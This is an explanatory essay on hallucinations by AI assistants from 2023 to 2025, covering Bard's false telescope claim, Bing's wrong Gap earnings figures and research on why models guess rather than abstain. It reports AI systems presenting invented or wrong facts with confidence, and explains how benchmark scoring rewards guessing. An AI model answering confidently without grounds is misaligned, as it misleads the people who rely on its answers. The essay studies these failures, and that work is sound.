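# High-profile hallucination failures of deployed AI assistants, 2023 to 2025

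## What a hallucination is, and what is disputed about its decline

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT sometimes state false or invented things in the same confident tone as true ones. Researchers and journalists call these statements hallucinations. A few became famous between 2023 and 2025: Google's chatbot Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in Google's own publicity, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and Google's search engine advised people to put glue on pizza.

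The companies that build these assistants have repeatedly announced that a new model hallucinates less than the old one. Together, the announcements suggest that assistants are becoming steadily more honest. Critics reply that fabrication never went away and that accounts of steady improvement omit this. The disagreement is partly about numbers and partly about definitions, because people who count hallucinations do not all count the same thing.

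### How a chat assistant produces an answer

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe three stages of training in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model learns grammar and a great many facts this way. But nobody labels the sentences in that text true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model is trained only on examples of fluent language.

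After pretraining, a model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. The other two stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Developers first train it on pairs of instructions and good responses. Then people compare alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the assistant towards responses that the second model scores highly. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In some versions, another AI system rates the responses rather than people.

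The finished assistant can answer in two ways. In closed-book answering, it relies on its parameters alone and looks nothing up, so a made-up citation comes out of the same calculation as a real one. With retrieval, software around the model searches the web or a set of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval gives the reader sources to check, but the system can choose a bad one. The invented court decisions came from closed-book answering, and the glue advice came from a web page that Google's system had fetched.

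### The terms

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

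A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents something that does not exist. Huang and colleagues give the example of an answer claiming that the Eiffel Tower's construction wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal of which there is no record.

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the source the model was given, whether or not the source is true. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. The summary is unfaithful because it places the origin in "mountain ranges" instead.

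Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions, counts a reply as an abstention if it says that the model is not certain of a value without checking a reliable source. The distinction between abstaining and answering is not always clear. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, classes replies that decline to answer and then suggest an answer anyway as partial abstentions.

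Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use its confidence to tell which answers to doubt. Separating right answers from wrong ones takes a different ability, which they call discrimination.

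These terms distinguish three faults that the word "hallucination" tends to blur: being false, being unsupported by a source, and being stated with more confidence than the model has grounds for. If a web page recommends glue and the assistant repeats the recommendation, the answer is false but faithful to its source. If a summary of the Nile passage added the river's correct length, which the passage does not give, the addition would be true but unsupported. A model that guesses a birthday, states it as certain and happens to be right has given a true answer with unwarranted confidence. An invented court decision in a legal brief has all three faults.

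Researchers disagree about which of these faults should count as hallucinations. The older usage concerned faithfulness to a source text, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats as the opposite of hallucination. This made sense for systems that summarised or translated texts. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors, so a false statement that began "I'm not sure, but maybe..." would not qualify.

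Kim and colleagues also checked how common their view is. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major research conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They then surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be separated from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work did this. The survey is small, but the choice of definition affects any claim about a trend. A model that learns to hedge its wrong answers hallucinates less under the strict definition, even if it gives just as many wrong answers.

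### The releases

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, as Prakash (2023) reported, and competitors followed quickly. These are the releases that matter most here:

- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, at first with a model from its GPT-3.5 series.
- February 2023: Google announces Bard, which it later renames Gemini.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- May 2024: Google adds AI Overviews, summaries written by a model, to the top of its search results in the United States.
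- April 2025: OpenAI releases o3, a "reasoning" model, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- September 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra, as AFP reported; Reuters covered the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 9to5Google the announcement of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The list mixes models with products. GPT-4 is a model that can answer without retrieving documents, whereas AI Overviews is a search feature built on retrieval, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

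### Two claims about the trend

AI companies have claimed that hallucinations are declining mostly when launching new models. On its GPT-4 page, OpenAI said the model was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual responses on the company's internal evaluations. Fortune (2023) repeated the figure the next day and added that the model might still invent information. When GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, ChannelNews' *Latest Version of ChatGPT Hallucinates Much Less* reported OpenAI's claim that the model had a much lower hallucination rate than its predecessor. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that its latest models had lower hallucination rates and that GPT-5 had "significantly fewer hallucinations especially when reasoning", though they still occurred.

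Each of these statements is the maker's own comparison, on tests the maker chose, and none is a claim that the rate fell at every step from 2022 onwards. That stronger claim comes only from reading the announcements together as a continuous trend.

The link to honesty also comes partly from OpenAI. Its September 2025 post describes abstention as part of humility, one of the company's core values. The post also cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, which ranks admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong. It seems fair to call newer models more honest if they admit uncertainty more often, but less so if they make fewer errors only because they have learned more facts.

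Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, put the pessimistic claim most bluntly when she told the Associated Press in August 2023, "This isn't fixable" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*). On her account, a language model only ever strings together plausible words and is correct only by chance. She allowed that developers could tune models to be right more often, so a falling error rate would not by itself refute her. She expected the remaining errors to be on more obscure subjects, where readers are less likely to notice them.

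Later versions of the claim rest more on measurement. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported "persistent factuality and calibration weaknesses" across leading models. Only three of the 36 models they tested gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. The questions were deliberately hard, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use. Yona and colleagues accept that models have improved, but argue that most of the gains came from storing more facts and that models have improved much less at telling what they know from what they don't. They limit the argument to closed-book questions with clear answers.

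I find it easiest to see how both sides can be right with some made-up numbers.

 

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other 60. Its successor has learned more facts, so it gets 60 right and guesses wrongly on the other 40. The error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, has fallen from 60% to 40%. The conditional hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, is 100% for both models. A company can report the first measure and a critic can cite the second, and both will be accurate.

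### Predictions that have come due

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in Delhi that the hallucination problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years. He added that at that point "we won't still talk about these", as O'Brien reported. In September 2025, three months after the two years had passed, OpenAI still called hallucinations a fundamental challenge for all large language models, so the second part of his forecast was wrong. The first part remains open to dispute because he gave no number for the improvement.

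Altman also saw a drawback to the most obvious solution, which was to have models say only what they were fully sure of. He said later in 2023 that developers could do this, but ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* quotes him as warning that such a model "won't have the magic that people like so much".

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, made the best-known forecast, also in June 2023, when he wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz recounts in *AI gets accurate* that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had heard nothing back. Marcus later posted that Suleyman defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model would still go wrong 20% of the time. If Marcus's account is accurate, the forecast was much weaker than it sounded.

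The forecast was wrong without the softer definition, and even the 20% version is hard to settle, because an error rate depends on the questions as much as on the model. On AA-Omniscience, the two most accurate models of late 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5, missed the 20% mark by a wide margin, though they would presumably have met it on easy questions.

Suleyman's later remarks are consistent with this. At a World Economic Forum session in Davos in 2024, he said he thought of hallucination "more as creativity". After he moved to Microsoft, he estimated that consistently accurate results would take two more generations of models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI actions*. Looking ahead to 2025 in *Agents of action*, he expected "enormous progress" on hallucinations but called them "still a critical blocker" to wider use.

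Others made bolder predictions. Marcus told The Jakarta Post (2025) that LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman had offered in 2023 to bet him any amount that hallucinations would be gone in three months. Crovitz, who co-runs the news-rating company NewsGuard, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024 because business customers would insist on it. In April 2024, Raza Habib, who ran the AI company Humanloop, predicted that the problem would be solved within a year.

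Habib at least had a technical argument, reported in Royle (2024), *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*. He said that models are surprisingly well calibrated before post-training, and that training on human preferences then undoes this. Developers would therefore only have to preserve that calibration. He may well be right about calibration, but a calibrated model can still be unable to pick out its own errors, as the 60% example shows, and the problem was still unsolved when Habib's year ended in April 2025.

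On the other side, Marcus predicted in September 2023 that GPT-5 would continue to hallucinate "if it's just a bigger version trained on more data", and said the same of GPT-6 (GZERO Media, *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?*, 2023). OpenAI's own statement about GPT-5 confirms the prediction about that model, even though GPT-5 was more than a bigger version, since it could also reason before answering. But Marcus's prediction was much safer than Suleyman's, because he did not say how many hallucinations he expected, and a handful is enough to prove him right.

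By the end of 2025, forecasters using play money on Manifold mostly did not expect a quick fix for hallucinations. The probability on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* was 8% that November. A follow-up question, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, stood at 40% in February 2026. The person who wrote each question decides what "fixed" means.

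## Bard's telescope error and the launch demonstrations of February 2023

In the second week of February 2023, Google and Microsoft each demonstrated a chatbot that they planned to build into web search. Both demonstrations contained false statements. Google's single error made world news within two days. Microsoft's demonstration had many more errors, but nobody published them for almost a week.

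### The advertisement

Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) that Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, Google's own language model, and drew on the web "to provide fresh, high-quality responses". He suggested, among other uses, that Bard could help explain the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old.

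The same day, Google posted a short animation of this example on Twitter. A user asks which of the telescope's new discoveries to tell a nine-year-old about, and Bard replies with three bullet points, which Digital Trends listed. The first was that Webb had spotted galaxies nicknamed "green peas" in 2023, and the second that it had captured images of galaxies more than 13 billion years old. The third, as quoted by Business Insider, was that Webb "took the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

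The third claim is false. The Very Large Telescope, a European observatory in Chile, took the first picture of an exoplanet (a planet outside our solar system) in 2004, and astronomers confirmed in 2005 that the object was a planet (Bove, 2023, *A robot's $100 billion error*). Webb did not launch until 2021.

Grant Tremblay, an astrophysicist at the Harvard & Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, pointed out the mistake and named the 2004 paper. The Shortcut's *Google's new Bard AI fluffs its first demo with factual blunder* also quotes his remark that an ordinary Google search for the first image of an exoplanet gave the right answer. Accounts differ on who found the error first. Quartz credits Tremblay, but Reuters claimed the discovery in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023).

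The error came to light on Wednesday 8 February, just before Google livestreamed a presentation about its AI plans from Paris. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with a group of invited testers. The spokesperson added that Google would combine their feedback with its own testing to make sure Bard met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". That promise repeats, nearly word for word, a sentence from Pichai's announcement, which Google wrote before anyone reported the error. Information Age found the advertisement still online after the story broke, with more than 1.3 million views.

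### How "Webb's first" may have become "the first"

The statement to Reuters did not explain where the false claim came from. The most plausible explanation is a conjecture about wording.

On 1 September 2022, NASA (2022) published a post headed "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World". The post opens "For the first time, astronomers have used NASA's James Webb Space Telescope" and describes a direct image of an exoplanet. This was the first such image taken by Webb. A reader who drops "its" from the heading, or takes "for the first time" to apply to the picture rather than to the telescope, ends up with a claim very close to Bard's. At least one news headline from that day, *NASA's James Webb releases first direct image of a planet* (2022), omitted the word "its".

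The rest of NASA's post would have corrected the misreading. It mentions that the Hubble Space Telescope had already photographed exoplanets. It also explains that astronomers had discovered and photographed HIP 65426 b, the planet in Webb's first exoplanet picture, with the Very Large Telescope in 2017.

If the conjecture is right, Bard's claim was a hallucination but not a fabrication, since the picture exists and Bard was wrong only about its place in history. Whether the claim came from the model's training or from a web page is harder to determine. Google said that Bard drew on the web, and the "green peas" bullet gives this some support. NASA did report that Webb had found such galaxies, and Bard dated the finding to 2023. That year was then five weeks old, and models rarely learn such recent news in training.

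Which fault occurred depends on what text Bard retrieved. If it fetched NASA's post, its answer was unfaithful to the source. If it fetched only the shortened headline, its answer was a fair reading of a misleading source. If it fetched nothing relevant, the model may have blended imperfectly recalled sentences about Webb's "firsts" from its training data, or guessed, which training tends to reward. Determining which explanation is correct would require a record of the text in Bard's input as well as its output.

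### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply that Wednesday. Press reports give different percentages mainly because they measured the fall at different times of day. Bloomberg's *Alphabet falls most in three months on Bard accuracy concerns* (2023) reported the shares down 9% at 11:26 a.m. in New York. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* reported them down just over 7% at the close. The best-remembered figure is Reuters' $100 billion in lost market value, which is about 7.4% of the $1.35 trillion that Bove gives as Alphabet's value the week before.

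Reuters attributed the $100 billion loss in Alphabet's market value to both the error and an event that "failed to dazzle". This was more careful than Bove's headline, which blamed the error alone. At the Paris event, Google did not explain how or when it would add Bard to its main search engine. Only a day earlier, Microsoft had launched a new Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. It had also told investors about the opportunity for its advertising business that day, according to the transcript of its *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Advertising pays for Google's search engine, so investors had a reason to sell Alphabet shares even without Bard's error. Microsoft's shares rose by around 3% on the Wednesday.

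The analysts reporters quoted that day mostly talked about competition. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Reuters that Google had been "scrambling" to catch up, and attributed the wrong answer to the rush. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's main business, though he thought the worry might be overblown.

The Reuters report and the Paris event came so close together that their effects can't be separated using the share price alone. The error probably made the fall worse, since it gave investors a vivid reason to believe that Google was behind. But the fall is a poor measure of how often Bard was wrong, because investors were pricing Google's future income from search. The Bing demonstration is good evidence of this, since it contained far more errors and Microsoft's shares rose the next day.

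### Microsoft's demonstration of Bing

The new Bing used retrieval. Microsoft (2023) described it as "grounded in web search results" when users are looking for information.

At the launch on 7 February, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, showed Bing giving the "key takeaways" from the latest quarterly results of the clothing company Gap (Fortune, 2023). The following Monday, Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who studies search engines, published *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (dkb.blog, 2023), which compared Bing's summary with Gap's own document. The summary's first sentence correctly gave net sales of $4.04 billion, up 2%, which Brereton thought Bing had copied directly. Most of the later figures were wrong, as a comparison with the press release (Gap Inc., 2022) confirms.

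| | Bing's summary | Gap's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Sales outlook | full-year growth in the "low double digits" | possible fall of "mid-single digits" in the last quarter |

The sales outlook is the worst of these because the rest of the release shows it was almost impossible. Gap's sales for the first nine months were already 6% lower than a year earlier. To grow by even 10% for the year, the company would have had to sell about $7 billion of clothes in the final quarter, after selling $4 billion in the previous one.

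The other three errors differ in kind. The gross margin is a real figure with the wrong label. The operating margin of 5.9%, which Brereton called "completely made up", appears nowhere in the release, but it may be half of a correct calculation. Gap's unadjusted operating margin was 4.6%, and adding back the 1.3 percentage points lost to the cost of ending its Yeezy clothing line gives 5.9%. The correct adjustment also removes a one-off gain of $83 million from the sale of a building, which brings the margin down to 3.9%. The match with Bing's figure could also be a coincidence. The $0.42 has no such obvious origin and seems more likely to have been invented.

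Brereton also made a mistake when he objected to Bing's statement that Gap's merchandise margin had fallen by 370 basis points (3.7 percentage points) and gave 480 as the adjusted figure. In Gap's release, 370 is the adjusted figure and 480 the unadjusted one, so Bing had this number right. Its summary still contained other errors, but Brereton's mistake shows how easily a careful person can confuse adjusted and unadjusted figures.

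The system had found the document but still got these figures wrong. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post from the product's first week, Microsoft said it planned to send the model four times as much source material for questions about "numbers from financial reports". This suggests that the model had been receiving only extracts and may have filled in what was missing. That would fit the invented outlook, which Gap discusses well down the release, but it fits the earnings figure less well because the correct number is near the top.

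The demonstration also compared Gap with the sportswear company Lululemon, and Brereton found wrong figures for both. Bing listed a "short cord length of 16 feet" among the drawbacks of a handheld vacuum cleaner, but the article it cited described a cordless model. Brereton later noted that a version with a cord exists under the same name, so Bing had probably merged two products. Bing also reported that a Mexico City bar had no ratings or reviews yet, although the bar had 500 reviews on Google.

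### Errors in examples that the companies chose

Bard's advertisement made three claims about the telescope, and one was false. Three claims are too few to estimate Bard's error rate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to about 91%. They were not random, because Google presumably picked this answer for looking good, so Bard's ordinary answers were probably no better. But the advertisement is famous only because it contained an error, and demonstrations without errors have largely been forgotten.

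Bing's summary has more figures to check, but they all come from one document and the errors may share a single cause, so they don't help much in estimating an error rate either. They do show that giving a model a source is not enough to make its answer faithful. Neither demonstration provides a baseline error rate for comparison with later models.

Questions chosen by someone outside the company are better evidence. Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, put news queries to Bing that same month and found confident answers with important errors, as Willison (2023) noted. For example, Bing dated a train derailment in Ohio to 9 February, when it had happened on 3 February. His test at least shows that Bing also made errors outside Microsoft's launch script.

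The two cases are much stronger evidence about the checks before launch. Google had three short claims to verify, and a search on its own engine would have exposed the false one in seconds. Microsoft also had time to check its answers. According to OnMSFT, Mehdi told the audience that his searches were real but had been recorded the day before, and Gap's release had been public since November. Either nobody at the two companies compared the answers with the facts, or somebody did and missed errors that outsiders found without special tools.

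The audience was little better at catching Bing's errors. In CNBC's *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, Brereton said he had not set out to look for any. Fortune attributed the missed errors to people's tendency to trust fluent, well-written answers. The kind of claim probably mattered too. An astronomer can quickly spot a false claim to a "first", but a wrong operating margin looks plausible until someone checks the company's accounts.

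Accounts differ on whether haste explains Google's error. Verdict reported that Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president for search, later testified in court that nobody could conclude the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft, though she admitted that it gave "a wrong answer". ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* repeats an earlier, more candid remark by Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, that Google had hesitated to turn the technology into a product because it "didn't think it was really ready". His account strongly suggests that competition had some effect on the timing.

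Google became more cautious in how it described Bard. In March, when Google opened the chatbot to the public, its *Try Bard and share your feedback* called Bard "an early experiment". Fortune (2023) reported that by July Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, was saying that Bard was "not really the place that you go to search for specific information" and advising people to check its answers with a search engine.

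## Why a chat model guesses instead of saying it does not know

Bard confidently gave a wrong answer about which telescope first photographed an exoplanet, and Bing did the same about Gap's adjusted earnings. Bard could have replied that it wasn't sure, and Bing that it hadn't found the figure. The most detailed explanation comes from a September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, which also supplied the birthday example in the first section. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech.

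One explanation has two parts. Pretraining produces a model that will get certain facts wrong even if every sentence it learned from was true. Post-training could then teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, so a good deal of guessing remains.

### From judging statements to producing them

Language models almost never misspell a word, but they often get birthdays wrong. To explain the difference, Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A model that reliably produces valid statements has in effect solved the judging problem too, so wherever judging is hard, producing must also be hard. Researchers have studied errors of judgement (classification errors) for decades.

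To make this precise, they imagine a test. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues then prove that

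err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a statement the model produces is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors;
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

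The proof treats the model's two kinds of mistake on the test separately. In the first, the model rates an error above the threshold. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The 2 in the formula comes from this ratio.

Now suppose the model assigns valid statements probabilities below the threshold. If δ is small, it produces below-threshold statements about as often as they occur in the training text. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the below-threshold output must be errors.

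Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If a birthday never appears in the training text, a model can do no better than chance on the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. If people writing about such birthdays always give a date, the bound is 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99.5% when δ is zero. A model that picked dates at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact here.

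This depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Training penalises a model for assigning low probability to text that appears in its training data. If the model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, and training would normally find such a simple adjustment.

Cleaner training data would not solve the problem, since the proof already assumes data without errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add that including more abstentions in the data would not remove most hallucinations either. A pretrained model that imitates its training text well will abstain about as often as abstentions appear in that text, and guess the rest of the time.

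### Facts that appear only once

A pretrained model gets more birthdays wrong when more of them are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 20%.

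Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to questions and answers. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the whole training set. For facts with no pattern behind them, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, and one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms make little difference at scale. With a billion examples they come to about one percentage point, leaving a bound of roughly 19% for a model with no miscalibration.

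The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other birthdays never appeared. The claim is not that models get the singletons wrong, since a model may well have memorised a birthday that it saw once. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound can't be raised much, because a simple method that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest has an error rate close to sr.

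The result covers only arbitrary facts, those that can't be worked out from other facts. It also fits the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since that date appears in many places. Other errors, such as miscounting letters, have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The number of letters in a word is not an arbitrary fact, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reliably gets the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out first, but reasoning would not help a model produce a birthday it had never seen.

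### The theorem of 2023 and the way out of it

The singleton result extends an earlier theorem. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that writes statements without any prompt. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and MF is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n. Their example is posts about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes.

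For their theorem, Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume that the facts are "regular", meaning that once the model has seen the training data, every statement it hasn't seen is equally likely to be true. They relax this last condition somewhat, but acknowledge that it may fail for facts with a mild pattern. For example, if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and will invent less.

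According to *Innovation* (2026), the theorem also defines a fact unusually, as any statement in the body of text the training data came from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the reading, suggested by their title, that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem applies only to models that are "calibrated" in the sense that they produce statements roughly as often as those statements occur in natural text. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question about an unfamiliar birthday would use that phrase far more often than people do in writing. It would therefore be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, even though its stated confidence would be sensible.

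Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. It would be very bad at predicting text, but that wouldn't matter to someone who wanted a correct answer. Bender's claim that hallucination "isn't fixable" therefore doesn't follow from these theorems, which apply to models that imitate text and leave open what post-training can do.

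The theory explains invented birthdays very well, but another limit means that it only partly explains the best-known failures of 2023. Kalai and Vempala note that books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, because their authors want people to notice them, so there is no statistical reason for a model to make up references. Many published court decisions and the first photograph of an exoplanet are presumably also mentioned in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that made-up references may come from limited capacity, since a model has to store an enormous number of facts in its parameters.

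### Marking that rewards a guess

If a model can escape by abstaining, why doesn't post-training teach it to abstain? For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", while Claude described an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none of them said that it didn't know or asked for context. (One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

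Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. Most tests of these models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. On these tests, a model can never improve its expected score by abstaining, however unsure it is.

If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, then under plain right-or-wrong marking a guess earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess. Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. The guess then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better.

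| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain marking) | 0 | 0.6 | guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. Its own formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) At any confidence level c, a guess earns c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t.

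Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this marking, a model that gives more wrong answers can rank higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, 24% against 22%, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

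This shows that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker, but not that models guess because of the tests. In the post that accompanied the paper, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models through developers, who use scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release. This is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment in which developers changed the marking and then trained a model differently as a result.

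But a company can evidently build a more cautious model before the main benchmarks reward abstention. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions, against 1% for o4-mini, while those benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

Scoring affects behaviour more directly when it is part of training. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. In the simplest version, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, so each lucky guess makes guessing more likely. *TIAR* (2026), which proposes a method for teaching abstention, criticises right-or-wrong rewards for this reason. This criticism is probably the strongest version of the argument about scoring, because it doesn't depend on what developers do with a leaderboard.

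### Confidence before and after post-training

Post-training can also damage a model's calibration in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence, a pair of plots that the Kalai papers of 2023 and 2025 both reprint. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer on a multiple-choice test with how often that answer was right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

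RLHF left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged but made the probabilities it assigned to its answers less informative. Its average score on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's set of exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

These plots are more than three years old and cover one model on multiple-choice questions. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) later separated the stages of post-training and found that most of the harm came from instruction tuning, in which models learn from examples of good responses. RLHF after instruction tuning did little further damage, even when it went on for longer. Longer instruction tuning and poorly distributed synthetic examples both made the harm worse.

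Later work has looked at how to undo the damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested three repairs on four open models of about seven or eight billion parameters, which developers had trained on human preferences. For the models whose calibration it plots, the untreated version was the worst calibrated, and a fine-tuning method designed to restore calibration did best. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, also helped. It never changes which answer the model ranks first, so its success suggests that some of the damage is only general overconfidence.

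Newer models can be better calibrated than older ones even if post-training worsens each model's calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The researchers noted that measuring calibration in longer answers was still an open problem.

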